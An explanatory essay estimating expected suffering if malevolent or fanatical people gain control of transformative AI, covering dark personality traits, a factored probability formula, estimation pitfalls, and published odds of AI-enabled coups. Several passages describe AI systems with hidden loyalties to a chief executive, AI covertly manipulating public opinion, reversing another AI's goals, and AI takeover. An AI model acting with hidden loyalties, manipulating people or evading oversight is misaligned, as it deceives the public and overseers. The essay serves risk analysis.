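# Estimating the expected suffering from malevolent control of transformative AI

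## What is being estimated, and who has tried

Malevolent control of transformative AI is a possible future in which cruel or hate-driven people decide what the most powerful AI systems do. Estimating the expected suffering from it means estimating how likely such people are to gain control and how much suffering they would then cause, and multiplying the two.

During the Great Purge, Joseph Stalin's secret police tortured hundreds of thousands of people until they confessed to invented acts of treason, and then executed them. Stalin turned on old comrades, gave detailed instructions for torture and ordered victims' loved ones to watch. But he depended on policemen, soldiers and clerks to carry out his orders, and he died in 1953. In *Reducing long-term risks from malevolent actors*, Althaus and Baumann (2020) imagine a Stalin or a Hitler without those limits. This ruler has AI that matches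 or exceeds human ability and does what he intends, so nobody is left to hold him back, and he can avoid death by copying his mind into a computer.

In this scenario the AI works as designed. Much AI safety research concerns alignment, which means getting AI systems to do what their makers or operators want, but alignment gives no protection when the operator is the danger. *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism*, an essay on the political side of the problem, says that an AI aligned with Stalin "probably won't usher in utopia".

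### The terms

*Transformative AI* is AI powerful enough to change society at least as much as the industrial revolution did. A system that could run most laboratories and factories without human staff would qualify, unlike one that only sped up office work. The *controller* is the person or small group that decides what the most powerful AI systems do, such as a head of government or a few officers after a coup. *Lock-in* means that nobody can any longer change the controller's values or end the controller's rule. Stalin's death gave his successors a chance to change course, which they would not have had under lock-in.

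The *dark traits* are four features of personality that psychologists study together. Althaus and Baumann describe them roughly as follows:

- Machiavellianism: manipulating and deceiving others for one's own ends, with an obsession with power or wealth. An official who befriends rivals in order to betray them shows it.
- Narcissism: an inflated sense of one's own importance and a craving for admiration. Dictators who pour money into personality cults are the standard example.
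- Psychopathy: boldness, callousness and impulsiveness, without empathy or guilt.
- Sadism: pleasure in other people's pain. Hitler had the slow hangings of the men who plotted to kill him in 1944 filmed, and according to his minister Albert Speer he watched the film again and again.

People who score high on one of these traits tend to score high on the others. *"Dark Triad" Model Organisms of Misalignment* (2026), which uses research on human personality to study antisocial behaviour in AI models, describes their common core as a tendency to maximise one's own benefit while disregarding, accepting or provoking harm to others. The estimate depends on which of these attitudes to harm a ruler has. A ruler who disregards harm causes *incidental suffering*, a by-product of other aims. Leopold II's regime in the Congo, driven more by greed than by hatred, is an example. A ruler who wants the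 harm, out of sadism or as punishment, causes *deliberate suffering*.

A *malevolent actor* is a person with strongly elevated dark traits. Almost everyone has these traits to some degree, and many people flatter a superior or enjoy a political opponent's embarrassment, but Althaus and Baumann mean the few who would take pleasure in watching torture or kill old friends to secure their position. *What is malevolence?*, a later survey of the psychological evidence, uses a broader definition that includes any tendency to disvalue other people's well-being or to fail to value it, and treats labels such as "psychopath" as resting on fairly arbitrary cut-offs. A broader definition makes a malevolent controller more likely but less harmful on average, so an estimate that based its probability on the broad definition and its consequences on Stalin would be too high.

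A *suffering risk*, or s-risk, is a risk of suffering on a scale far beyond anything that has happened on Earth. A regime could cause suffering on this scale by spreading its prison camps to thousands of planets or, if minds run on computers can feel, by tormenting trillions of them.

The *expected value* of an uncertain quantity is the sum of its possible amounts, each multiplied by its probability. A 1% chance of a flood that does $10 million of damage has an expected cost of $100,000. For suffering the sum is

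E = p₁s₁ + p₂s₂ + p₃s₃ + …

where each p is the probability of one outcome and each s is the suffering in it. An outcome with a chance of one in ten thousand can dominate the sum if it contains a million times more suffering than the likely ones. Some people find that result unacceptable and prefer to give rare extremes less weight. Suffering also lacks a ready-made unit like the dollar. One substitute is the *full-scale unit*, the suffering that would result if someone turned all reachable resources, in space as well as on Earth, to producing it. Every other amount is then a fraction of one.

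### Sadists, believers and leaders who are both

Some people who might do great harm with powerful AI would do so because they think their enemies deserve it, not because they have a particular taste for cruelty. *Ideological fanaticism* combines dogmatic certainty, hatred of an outgroup and readiness to use any violence for the cause. (Philosophers also use "fanaticism" in a different sense, for letting tiny chances of enormous outcomes decide an expected-value calculation.) *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* bases this definition on Nazism, totalitarian communism and religious fundamentalism, and argues that fanaticism is most dangerous when all three parts are present. The Khmer Rouge expressed dogmatic certainty in one of its slogans, which held that Angkar, its ruling organisation, "cannot make mistakes". A Nazi who thought his racial theories were only probable might still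 be argued out of them. Hatred is less dangerous without a willingness to use violence. Strong conviction alone is not fanaticism either, as with Martin Luther King Jr., who held radical views for his time but was open to evidence, looked for allies across racial lines and opposed violence.

Malevolence and fanaticism can occur separately. The serial killer Ted Bundy had no real ideology. People like him hurt others for their own satisfaction and would not give up much for a cause. A sincere believer, by contrast, may be kind at home and ready to die for the movement, and commits atrocities out of moral conviction. *Two sources of human misalignment that may resist a long reflection* distinguishes the two by motive. Sadists enjoy inflicting suffering, while fanatics may believe that inflicting it on wrongdoers is morally good. This belief is an extreme form of *retributivism*, the view that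 wrongdoers deserve to suffer and that their suffering is good in itself. Mild versions are common in ordinary thinking about crime. The fanatic's version is alarming because the wrongdoers may include everyone outside the ideology, and therefore most of humanity.

Some leaders are both malevolent and fanatical. Stalin very probably had strong dark traits, but *What is malevolence?* points out that he also repeatedly risked prison and death for communism before he held power, which would be odd for a pure egoist. This combination seems to be normal among leaders of fanatical movements, for several plausible reasons. People with dark traits may like a doctrine that justifies what they already want to do. Narcissism may lead someone to found a creed or repackage an old one, and callousness helps in leading a violent movement. The followers who make up most of the movement are often ordinary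 people looking for meaning and certainty, and their loyalty blinds them to their leader's character.

Because of this overlap, adding the two probabilities overstates the chance of getting either kind of controller. Suppose, for illustration, that 5% of possible controllers are malevolent, 5% are fanatical and 3% are both. The chance that a controller is malevolent, fanatical or both is then 5 + 5 − 3 = 7%. Simple addition would give 10%, because it counts controllers who are both, such as Stalin, twice.

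Many destructive rulers also fit neither description. The Mongols killed enormous numbers of people in their conquests, arguably for the sake of empire and with little ideology. A similar conqueror today might cause vast incidental suffering without wanting anyone to suffer forever.

### Attempts so far

The usual starting point is Althaus and Baumann's 2020 work. They argue that dictators with evident dark traits have come to power many times, naming Hitler, Mao, Stalin, Saddam Hussein, Mussolini, Pol Pot and Ceaușescu, among others. Some of these men had a direct part in the worst atrocities of the twentieth century. Althaus and Baumann concede that this is only a correlation. Political instability or extremist ideology may explain more than character does, and historians may look for dark traits in leaders who did harm and miss them in leaders who did good. In reply, they point to people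 who rose in fairly autocratic systems and governed comparatively well, such as Atatürk, Gorbachev and Lee Kuan Yew. A few hand-picked examples on each side cannot show how much character matters, but the argument depends on little more than character mattering sometimes, and the examples make that hard to doubt.

The inference from past atrocities to the long-term future is weaker. Althaus and Baumann suspect that the damage Hitler, Stalin and Mao did to international cooperation persists, but grant that nobody can know what would have happened without these leaders, since the Second World War also led to the founding of the United Nations. They expect malevolent leaders to make great-power war, reckless decisions and global totalitarianism more likely, but call the evidence for these links "fairly weak".

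Transformative AI increases the harm a malevolent leader could do. A risk-loving leader might ignore warning signs and build a system that nobody can control. One who readily makes threats might turn a dispute between AI-armed powers into a catastrophe. Advanced technology would also give a sadist means of causing suffering that no earlier sadist had, and a permanent world dictatorship would remove the checks on the dictator's power. From this they conclude that keeping such people out of power is worthwhile on almost any moral view. They do not assign a probability to any of these steps or calculate an expected loss.

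80,000 Hours, an organisation that advises people on high-impact careers, has a short profile called *Risks from malevolent actors*. It lists the problem as "sometimes recommended", calls its size relative to other problems unclear and reports very little work on it. Buhler (2023), in *Breakdowns of conditions for malevolence to cause an AGI-related long-term catastrophe*, made a branching list of routes by which a malevolent actor's aims could end up in a powerful AI, but gave no number for any branch. The list supplements a research agenda whose open questions include whether anyone could assign probabilities to such conditions and estimate the expected loss.

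Two researchers who took up that agenda tried ranking actors instead. They proposed judging how dangerous an actor is by its goals, its willingness to take extreme action, and its money, talent and computing power. Willingness matters because many people with extreme views will never act on them. Resources can change fastest, because a small group that infiltrates an AI company could obtain a powerful system overnight. The scheme can help sort actors into more and less worrying groups, but the researchers expressly offered no probabilities and ordered their own example scenarios by intuition.

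In *Overview and Analysis of Transformative AI Misuse*, Martin scores misuse scenarios from 1 to 10 on plausibility and on severity, meaning how likely each is to end in existential catastrophe, the permanent loss of humanity's long-term potential. Lasting totalitarianism with global reach scores low on plausibility and moderate to high on severity. Martin presents the scores as first impressions without rigorous evidence. The experts who answered the 2019 survey that prompted the exercise were hardly more confident, rating their certainty in their own answers at a median of 2 out of 7. The larger problem for estimating suffering is that the severity scale doesn't measure it. A dictatorship that only stifled progress forever and a regime that tortured billions forever would both score 10, because both would count as certain existential catastrophes.

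More recent work has supplied data for single factors. *What is malevolence?* gathers figures on how common dark traits are, and *Long-term risks from ideological fanaticism* adds a survey on eternal punishment and estimates of how many people hold fanatical views. Online discussions offer looser guesses about a person's coherent extrapolated volition (CEV), which is roughly what that person would want after learning more and thinking longer. A commenter on *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* guessed that around 1% of people have more sadism than empathy once they are under no pressure. Another essay, *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, is more hopeful, though it accepts that Putin has done terrible things. The two essays' positions imply very different amounts of suffering from the same ruler.

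As of December 2026, nobody appears to have published an estimate that covers every step from the chance that someone seizes control through AI to the amount of suffering that would follow.

### What a number is for

One use of an estimate is to help people who want to reduce future suffering decide how to divide money and working years between this problem and others, such as AI that escapes human control by accident. All of these problems are plausibly serious, so that description doesn't help them choose. An estimate that is right only to within a factor of a hundred can still be enough to choose between problems that differ by a factor of ten thousand. If the difference is smaller, the estimate at least shows that the choice is close.

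The other use is to find out which uncertainty matters most. In an invented example, the chance that a small group gains control is between 1% and 10%, the chance that this group is malevolent or fanatical is between 5% and 20%, and the resulting suffering is between a hundred-thousandth and a tenth of the full-scale unit. Multiplying the low ends gives 0.000000005 and multiplying the high ends gives 0.002, which is 400,000 times as large. Knowing the first probability exactly would reduce that ratio to 40,000, while knowing the amount of suffering exactly would reduce it to 40. With ranges like these, a researcher with a year available should study what such rulers would do with their power before refining the chance that a small group gains control, unless a year's work would barely narrow the range for suffering.

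## Breaking the estimate into factors

Three numbers are too few for a serious estimate. A small group's chance of gaining control depends on how fast AI develops and how many powers compete. The amount of suffering depends on whether the group causes lasting suffering at all, how much it spends on it and how bad it is for the victims. Separating these questions gives six factors, which one multiplies for each kind of world that might come about and then adds up:

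E = sum over all W of P(W) × P(C | W) × P(H | C, W) × P(S | H, C, W) × f × i

The vertical bar means "given that", so P(C | W) is the probability of C in a world of kind W.

- P(W) is the probability of a kind of world, such as one where AI goes from roughly human ability to far beyond it within months and a single power dominates. The kinds must not overlap, and together they must cover every possibility.
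- P(C | W) is the chance that a person or small group becomes the controller in such a world.
- P(H | C, W) is the chance that this controller is malevolent, fanatical or both.
- P(S | H, C, W) is the chance that such a controller creates lasting suffering. Some would not: a ruler might kill his enemies quickly and then lose interest.
- f is the fraction of all reachable resources that goes into the suffering.
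- i is its intensity, meaning the suffering that each unit of resources produces, as a fraction of the most it could produce.

Multiplying f by i gives the suffering in full-scale units. A regime that spent 1% of reachable resources on prisons a tenth as bad as the worst possible ones would cause 0.01 × 0.1 = 0.001 units. If "resources" means usable energy, f also accounts for duration, because a regime that collapses early has used only part of the available energy.

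Both f and i are averages over many possible rulers, and multiplying them can give too low an estimate, because the rulers who devote the most resources to suffering will probably also choose the worst kinds. Suppose two rulers are equally likely, one who devotes 1% of resources at 1% intensity and one who devotes 50% at 50%. Each factor averages 25.5%, and the product of the averages is 6.5% of a full-scale unit. The true average is 12.5%, nearly twice as much. It is safer to multiply f by i for each type of ruler and then average the results. The estimate sums over worlds for a similar reason. Very fast progress might make a takeover easier and also leave fewer people able to resist what follows, and averaging each factor over all worlds first would lose that connection.

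### Fractions instead of totals

To estimate total suffering, we would have to estimate how many stars our descendants can reach, how many minds each star could support and whether minds run on computers feel anything. Each answer is uncertain by many orders of magnitude, and nobody can check the total. Most of these unknowns don't affect the fraction of resources a ruler spends on punishment. If astronomers halved their estimate of the reachable universe, a ruler who spent a thousandth of it on punishment would still be spending a thousandth. A fraction also cannot exceed 1, and people can compare it with the share of a state's budget that goes to prisons and secret police.

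This approach has a precedent in work on good futures. *No Easy Eutopia* (2025), published by Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, assigns 0 to human extinction and 1 to a best feasible future, meaning one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go. On a similar scale, Forethought's *Better Futures* works with the view that, if humanity survives this century, the future will be less than a tenth as good as it could be. People can debate that figure without first agreeing on the number of galaxies.

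Small fractions are easy to misread, however. *No Easy Eutopia* counts 20 billion galaxies that our descendants could affect. A regime that devoted the whole Milky Way to torture and never went further would therefore cause one 20-billionth of a full-scale unit, or 0.00000000005, yet it would be worse than everything in human history combined. The scale also assumes that suffering is proportional to the resources behind it, so someone who thinks the second trillion victims matter less than the first would need a different scale. Comparing the result with a present-day problem such as malaria requires converting it back into a total, which involves guesswork.

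### Routes to an AI with harmful aims

The formula describes the simplest case, in which a harmful person gains control of an AI and the AI obeys. Buhler's branching list includes this route and several less obvious ones. Buhler defines harmful aims as valuing punishment, conflict, destruction, death or harm for its own sake, so an AI that wiped out humanity while making paperclips would not qualify. This category is too broad for an estimate of suffering, because an AI that aimed only to kill everyone would soon leave nobody to suffer. P(S | H, C, W) has to exclude such cases.

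The case of an obedient AI has the most branches. A malevolent actor may run a laboratory that competes honestly and wins, or one that catches up using material it stole, bought from a criminal or picked up after a public leak. Each of these branches also requires that no rival AI overpowers the new one straight away. Alternatively, the actor may take over the leading laboratory's AI as a senior employee, through a government that can coerce the laboratory, or by hacking. All these branches add to P(C | W). Keeping them separate helps because the chance that a successful actor is malevolent may differ between ministers, engineers and hackers.

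Another route to suffering begins with a person whose wishes are bad but not catastrophic, which the AI makes worse by extrapolating. Suppose a ruler wants the leaders of a rebellion punished, and asks the AI to work out what he would want after long reflection. The AI might conclude that he would want everyone who sympathised with them punished too, without end. A narrow definition of malevolence excludes this ruler from H, so the estimate omits the suffering he causes. One can widen H to include him, or add a separate class for less harmful controllers with its own, presumably lower, P(S | H, C, W).

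A similar ruler might also specify his wishes badly. If he wants prisoners to suffer until they confess, but the AI learns only that prisoners should suffer, the result could be far worse than he intended. Such errors affect P(S | H, C, W), f and i, because the amount of suffering no longer depends on what the ruler can tolerate. Errors could also reduce suffering, for instance if the AI faked convincing recordings of torture without torturing anyone. But a mistake in a cruel plan doesn't reliably make it harmless, since causing pain requires much less precision than building a good society.

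The last direct route is an attack on somebody else's AI. The attacker reverses the AI's goals, so that it works against whatever it used to promote, or builds a second AI to oppose the first. Buhler notes that this leads to catastrophe only if the original AI's goals included welfare and gave more weight to outcomes that affected more beings. Reversing a chess program's goals would only make it lose at chess, but an AI with the goal of filling the galaxies with happy lives might instead fill them with miserable ones, with f close to 1. The attacker need not become the controller and may not survive, so P(C | W) does not cover this route. The estimate therefore needs a separate term, equal to the chance of a successful attack multiplied by f and i.

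Malevolent people could also cause suffering without controlling or corrupting the most powerful AI, by making conflict more likely. Buhler suggests reusing the same list of routes for this, replacing harmful aims with a preference for conflict. A spiteful president might prefer mutual ruin to a compromise, or give that preference to the AI that negotiates for the country. This needs its own term too, combining the chance that such a person leads one of several powers, how much that raises the chance of a catastrophic conflict, and the suffering in that conflict. Only the increase in the chance of conflict belongs in the estimate, because some wars would break out under decent leaders too. The size of that increase depends heavily on how many powers there are.

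### What to count, against what, and until when

One can estimate suffering alone or the net value of the outcome, which also counts whatever is good in it. Suppose a dictator spends half of all resources on happy lives for his followers and 1% on tormenting his enemies at full intensity. The suffering is 0.01 of a full-scale unit, however it is weighed against happiness. The net value is 0.5 − 0.01 = +0.49 if happiness and suffering weigh equally, but 0.5 − 1 = −0.5 if suffering weighs a hundred times as much. Net value therefore depends on the relative weight of suffering, about which thoughtful people disagree enormously.

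The estimate also depends on how a moral theory adds up good and bad things. Forethought considers theories on which extra good things add less and less value up to a ceiling, while bad things count separately. On one natural version, using one part in 10²² of all resources for bad things would keep the future below half the value of the best feasible one. Counting only suffering avoids most of this dispute, but it gives no weight to the happiness of the dictator's followers.

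The next choice is between total and counterfactual harm. Total harm is all the suffering that malevolent or fanatical controllers would cause, and counterfactual harm is that total minus the suffering that would occur under whoever would otherwise have been in control. Suppose a general's coup would lead to 0.001 of a full-scale unit. If someone stops the general, there is an even chance that a constitutional government will run the AI and cause 0.00001, and an even chance that a rival officer will seize it and cause 0.0004. The alternative averages 0.000205, so stopping the general prevents about 0.0008. If the rival were as cruel as the general, stopping the general would prevent only about 0.0005. Total harm measures how bad the danger is, but a donor who wants to know what a safeguard is worth needs the counterfactual figure.

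The alternative to control by a malevolent person might be a rogue AI. Forethought's *Human Takeover Might be Worse than AI Takeover* (2025), a rough research note, compares a person who uses AI to seize the world with an AI that seizes it for itself. It leans towards the view that AI takeover would be less bad, partly because humans are more likely to act from sadism or revenge. If that is right, subtracting the suffering expected under a rogue AI removes little deliberate suffering from the estimate.

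Current AI models may be kinder than the average human, but according to the note, the estimate should compare the AIs and humans that would take over the world, not average ones. A successful AI takeover would be evidence that the AI's training had failed, just as a person's willingness to take over is evidence of dark traits. Using the character of an average citizen, or even an average politician, to estimate P(H | C, W) would ignore this evidence.

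Every factor has to refer to the same period. In *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022), Carlsmith set a deadline of 2070 for every step in an estimate of the chance that AI systems permanently disempower humanity. Readers can easily misunderstand an estimate that has no deadline. The blogger who writes as Bentham's Bulldog put the chance that nobody builds superintelligent AI agents at 10%. Harms, an alignment researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, had to ask what period this covered, and learned that it extended into the very distant future.

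An estimate for malevolent control depends on two dates, the deadline for gaining control (for example, the end of this century) and the date at which one stops counting the suffering. Under lock-in, almost all of the suffering would come after 2100, so the count has to run for as long as the suffering lasts, even if the estimate covers only takeovers that happen by 2100.

### Why long chains tend to come out too low

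In August 2015 the statistician Nate Silver gave Donald Trump a 2% chance of winning the Republican presidential nomination. Silver had listed six stages that Trump needed to get through and assigned each a probability of 50%, which gives 1.6% when multiplied together. After Trump got through the first four, Silver's method implied a 25% chance (0.5 × 0.5), but prediction markets had it at 74%. In *The Multiple Stage Fallacy*, Yudkowsky treats this as a clear case of a general error, in which people divide an event into stages, give each a moderate probability and multiply until the event looks very unlikely.

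One problem is that later stages depend on earlier ones. A candidate who has already won several primaries is stronger than the same candidate looked the summer before, and Silver's figures for the last stages probably did not allow for that. Fallacy Files' *The Independence Fallacy* recounts a similar mistake at Sally Clark's murder trial in England in 1999. A paediatrician multiplied the chance of a cot death in a family like Clark's, about 1 in 8,500, by itself to get about 1 in 73 million for two such deaths. This is valid only if one cot death has no bearing on the risk of another, but siblings share parents and a home. Clark spent three years in prison before a court overturned the conviction.

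People also leave out other routes to the same outcome. The blogger Bentham's Bulldog multiplied five stages to reach a 2.6% chance of existential catastrophe from misaligned AI. Harms pointed out that the chain did not include evil people using an AI that obeyed them. Bentham's Bulldog had separately put that danger at 8%, about three times as high. Similarly, a chain for malevolent control that covered only the obedient AI would omit the sabotaged AI and the spiteful president.

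The other source of error is a reluctance to give very high probabilities. Multiplying five stages at 90% each gives 59%, and five at 80% gives 33%. Anyone reluctant to go above 80% can therefore make almost any event look improbable by adding stages. Yudkowsky thought that people who have read a lot about overconfidence are especially prone to this, and advised against multiplying stages in this way at all.

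That advice goes too far. The rule that the probability of several things all happening is the product of their conditional probabilities is a theorem, and it is correct for any number of stages. Jeff Kaufman, whose long chain of estimates for cryonics (freezing the dead in the hope of reviving them) Yudkowsky had called egregious, replied that the figures were already conditional and that one path really was far likelier than the rest. Carlsmith adds that a very short argument, or a direct guess at the conclusion, can hide how many things have to go right. The difference that honest conditioning makes is easy to see with invented numbers for control, harmful character and lasting suffering:

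Each judged on its own: 0.05 × 0.02 × 0.02 = 0.00002

Each judged given the ones before: 0.05 × 0.20 × 0.30 = 0.003

The first line uses the share of harmful people in the whole population and the chance that an ordinary ruler creates lasting suffering. The second uses the share of harmful people among those who have just seized control through AI, and the chance that one of these harmful people creates lasting suffering. Both lines have the same number of stages, but the second gives an estimate 150 times as large.

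Conditioning each factor on the earlier ones is difficult. Bentham's Bulldog defended the five-stage estimate by saying that each stage was explicitly conditional on the earlier ones. Harms replied that calling the stages conditional does not prove that they were estimated that way. Yudkowsky similarly argues that people adjust their beliefs much less when they imagine a surprise than when they experience one. For malevolent control, it helps to imagine the takeover in detail before judging the next factor: someone planned it, others went along, and every legal and technical safeguard failed. A ruler who emerges from such events is unlikely to be a typical person, and the institutions that might have restrained a cruel ruler have already failed.

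Carlsmith checked the estimate in two other ways, by repeating it with fewer steps and by rephrasing it as the chance that things go well. Carlsmith also accepted that the result was a lower bound, since catastrophe could happen in ways the premises did not cover. The original estimate was about 5%, and low and high guesses for the individual premises gave a range of roughly 0.1% to 40%. A year after publication, Carlsmith raised the estimate to more than 10%.

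A chain of estimates can also give too high a result. Harms imagines someone who divides the next hundred years into single years and assigns each a 99% chance that humanity survives superintelligence. This implies a 63% chance of extinction within the century, even though each yearly figure sounds optimistic. In the formula for malevolent control, the risk of overestimating comes mostly from f and i. Avoiding extreme figures lowers the product when the true probability of a stage is 95%, but raises it when the true fraction of resources is one in a billion. In the second case, someone who chose 1% for f because it felt modest would overstate the suffering by a factor of ten million, far more than cautious guesses for the four probabilities are likely to lower the estimate.

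## How likely a person or small group is to gain control through AI

Even a dictator has to bargain with the soldiers, officials and workers he depends on, because they can refuse orders or strike. AI that could do all of their work would remove the need to bargain. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), by Tom Davidson, Lukas Finnveden and Rose Hadshar, describes three conditions under which a small group could then take over a state, even an established democracy:

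- The AI systems that replace soldiers and officials might obey only the head of an institution, such as a president, whatever the law says.
- AI systems might have hidden loyalties, so that they appear to serve the public while working for whoever arranged their training.
- A few executives or officials might have exclusive access to systems far better than anyone else's at strategy, persuasion, hacking and weapons design.

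In AXRP's podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson thinks that an army of machines would be vulnerable to a coup even if only 10% of them obeyed the plotter, provided the other 90% did nothing during a constitutional crisis. He draws on Naunihal Singh's book *Seizing Power*, which explains military coups as a problem of coordination. Most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side, so a small force, such as the ten soldiers who were enough for Ghana's 1981 coup, can succeed if it convinces the others that everyone has already accepted the new regime.

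Power could also shift more slowly, without a coup. *Extreme power concentration*, Hadshar's profile for 80,000 Hours, describes an economic route and an informational one. Governments have a selfish reason to look after their citizens, because healthy, contented people work more, pay more tax and rebel less. If AI companies paid most of the taxes, that reason would disappear, and governments might mainly serve the companies even if elections continued. A company with a temporary monopoly on the best AI might also become so rich that no government could overrule it. About half of world GDP, roughly $50 trillion a year, pays for human labour, and much of that could go to whoever supplied the AI that replaced workers.

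The informational route depends on people failing to notice what is happening. They may come to rely on AI advisers that subtly favour their developers, or events may move too fast for anyone without the best AI to follow. Hadshar doubts that this alone would lead to extreme concentration of power, but expects it to weaken resistance to the other routes. A forecaster who is asked about coups will probably leave the slow routes out of the estimate, though they could end with the same few people in control.

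### What might keep power spread out

The simplest reason for optimism is that no one may get far enough ahead to take control. If AI that does AI research speeds up progress only a little, competitors can catch up, and several companies will have systems of similar strength. Davidson thinks having even two independent developers would help a great deal. Each could inspect the other's AI for hidden loyalties, and a military robot could run on one company's system while the other company's system could shut the robot down.

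Competition between AI projects offers less protection against a head of state. A president with authority over the military's buyers could persuade them to buy obedient machines without having a technical lead. Governments can also end the competition. In the AI Futures Project's *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world*, a fictional scenario with commentary, one company starts three to six months ahead of its American rivals. The US government then merges all the projects to stay ahead of China, without knowing that the leading company's AI is loyal to its chief executive. The commentary acknowledges that a takeover would be harder if several teams continued to have similar capabilities.

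The law is another obstacle. American soldiers are loyal to the Constitution and strongly expect their colleagues to be, so it is very hard for a president to get their help in breaking it. Davidson believes that the spirit of the Constitution clearly rules out a robot army that answers to the president alone. But the text never mentions robots, and a president could argue that they should obey the commander-in-chief, as drones already do. The people who write new rules may also lose their independence. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Most Think Governance Is Failing* (2026), one of respondents' main fears was that AI companies would gain power over the governments meant to oversee them.

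Self-interest may be a stronger protection than law. Almost everyone would lose from a takeover, including most of the people who are powerful now, so generals, judges, executives and legislators all have reason to stop each other. But they can do this only if they see a takeover coming and trust one another to resist it. Singh's account of coups shows how that trust can fail. A majority may dislike the plotters and still give way, because each person expects the rest to. Fear of a takeover can also encourage one, since someone who believes a rival is about to seize power has a reason to act first.

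These obstacles affect company executives and heads of state differently. An executive would have to hide the AI's loyalty, perhaps for years, from employees, outside testers and rivals, any of whom might later find a better way to examine an old copy. Davidson also expects armies to use hundreds of specialised systems, which the company would have to keep under its control while military contractors checked the designs. A president could carry out most of the seizure of power openly and claim a legal right at each stage. But a company has the most powerful AI from the start, while a president would have to take control of it. Davidson sees considerations on both sides and does not conclude which kind of coup is more likely.

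### Published probabilities

Historical coup rates are a poor guide to how likely someone is to seize control through AI. Military coups almost never happen in mature democracies, but these democracies have been protected by the fact that anyone seizing power needs the cooperation of soldiers and officials, and AI could remove that need. Takeovers by elected leaders are somewhat more common. Venezuela was a fairly healthy democracy for decades before its leaders turned it into an authoritarian state, and Hungary has moved in the same direction. Political scientists call the gradual removal of checks on a leader democratic backsliding, and some call it an executive coup when it ends in authoritarian rule.

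Davidson has twice put the chance of an AI-enabled coup in the United States at about 10%. In one of those cases, an interview for the Future of Life Institute's podcast, republished as The Cognitive Revolution's *What if Humans Weaponize Superintelligence*, Davidson guessed "10% or something" over the next 30 years, compared with around 2% from existing political trends without AI. The estimate is for a seizure of power over one country, and Davidson had both presidents and company leaders in mind as possible perpetrators. Asked about the next five years, Davidson gave no figure but said the risk was real because AI might take over AI research within about three years.

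On the other occasion, an interview with AXRP, Davidson gave no period for the 10% estimate and called it "very made up". Davidson considered some developments likely, such as a very small number of companies developing superhuman AI and their leaders wanting somewhat more influence. Two others seemed less likely, at about 40% each: that someone in a position to seize control takes a really egregious step before the world has put safeguards in place, and that the plan then works. Multiplying these gives 0.4 × 0.4 = 16%, which Davidson lowered to around 10% for the remaining uncertainty. While explaining this, Davidson noticed that companies and presidents offer separate routes, so the total should perhaps be higher. If each route had an independent 10% chance, the chance of at least one success would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.9 = 19%.

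Members of the AI Futures Project have published guesses of between 2% and 20% for the chance that a company's chief executive uses AI to become dictator, provided that AI systems do not take over themselves. The context makes clear that they mean effective dictatorship over the world. They gave no deadline, and said that the probability would be larger if it included small groups. The top of their range is twice Davidson's figure, even though a chief executive ruling the world is a much narrower event than anyone seizing the United States. Unless the missing deadline and the condition about AI takeover explain the gap, the more worried members of the team disagree with Davidson about more than definitions.

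A commenter on *How an AI company CEO could quietly take over the world* found the story much less plausible. In it, the AI quietly promotes the executive's reputation, for instance through the social media algorithms it runs. The commenter thought the odds of world dictatorship were tiny to begin with and doubted that such manipulation could raise them more than tenfold. If they started at 1 in 10,000, a tenfold increase would make them 1 in 1,000, far below the team's lowest guess. The commenter admitted to knowing little about how easily such methods can shift political power. The objection also applies mainly to persuasion and is weaker against someone who controls an army of machines.

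Expert surveys have larger samples, but they cover related events, such as countries becoming authoritarian. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 that included a question on how many of the ten largest economies would be authoritarian in 2040. Two of them, China and Russia, are authoritarian now, and the median expert expected little change. Asked to assume that AI can match or surpass the best humans at both mental and physical tasks by 2030, the median expert gave about a 25% chance that two of the eight large democracies would become authoritarian.

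That answer implies that the average democracy's risk of backsliding is at least roughly 6%, because a 25% chance of losing two countries is an expected loss of half a country out of eight. Cases in which only one democracy fell would raise the average. The 6% figure is close to Davidson's 10%, but it covers backsliding from any cause, not just a small group's use of AI, and it applies only if progress is rapid. It also gives little indication of how long the new regimes would last.

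The MIT AI Risk Initiative's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence* reports estimates of the risk from "power centralization", but this category is too broad for them to be used as the probability of a coup. The study used the Delphi method, in which experts give estimates, see the group's answers and may revise their own. The 272 experts put power centralization among the five most severe risks from AI, with a chance above 10% of catastrophic harm by 2030 even if governments and companies made reasonable efforts to prevent it. The category includes the unfair distribution of AI's benefits, and catastrophic harm could mean $100 billion in damage. A few companies could cause that much harm by driving competitors out of business, without anyone seizing a state.

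The direct guesses all lie between 2% and 20%, but they are not independent. The AI Futures Project's scenario draws heavily on Forethought's work on coups, and Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar all commented on the scenario before publication. People who spend their careers on a danger are also more likely than others to think it serious. A range of 1% to 20% seems reasonable for the probability of a takeover this century of the country that leads in AI, with no strong reason to prefer either end.

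### From one country to the world

The amount of suffering that could result depends on how much of the world's future the new ruler controls. 80,000 Hours points out that no institution today, not even the US government, makes all the important decisions, and that someone who seized one government could still be far from controlling everyone's future. A coup in a country without advanced AI would be a disaster for the people who live there, but others would still control the most powerful systems.

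A coup in the leading country could let its ruler dominate all other countries, because very fast AI progress might give that country overwhelming military and economic superiority. Forethought named the United States as the leader in 2025 and China as a possible later leader. According to Davidson, a ruler with such a lead could conquer other countries, sell them AI with hidden loyalties, or give chosen foreign politicians exclusive help in taking power.

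The probability of this step can be estimated by multiplying the chance that the country's lead is large enough, given that the coup has happened, by the chance that the new ruler then uses that lead successfully. With invented figures of 10% for the coup, 40% for a sufficient lead and 70% for successful use, the chance of world control by this route is 0.1 × 0.4 × 0.7 = 2.8%. If the chance of a sufficient lead is only 10%, the result falls to 0.7%.

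There are two reasons to set these conditional figures higher than for an ordinary government. First, fast progress and a large lead make both a coup at home and domination abroad easier, so a successful coup is evidence that the lead is large. Second, a coup changes how a country uses its lead. Davidson thinks a democratic United States would be unlikely to take everything for itself, because many of its powerful groups value trade and foreign allies, and its companies would compete to sell AI abroad at lower prices. A dictator could end that competition, charge the rest of the world as much as it could pay, and use the profits to pull further ahead.

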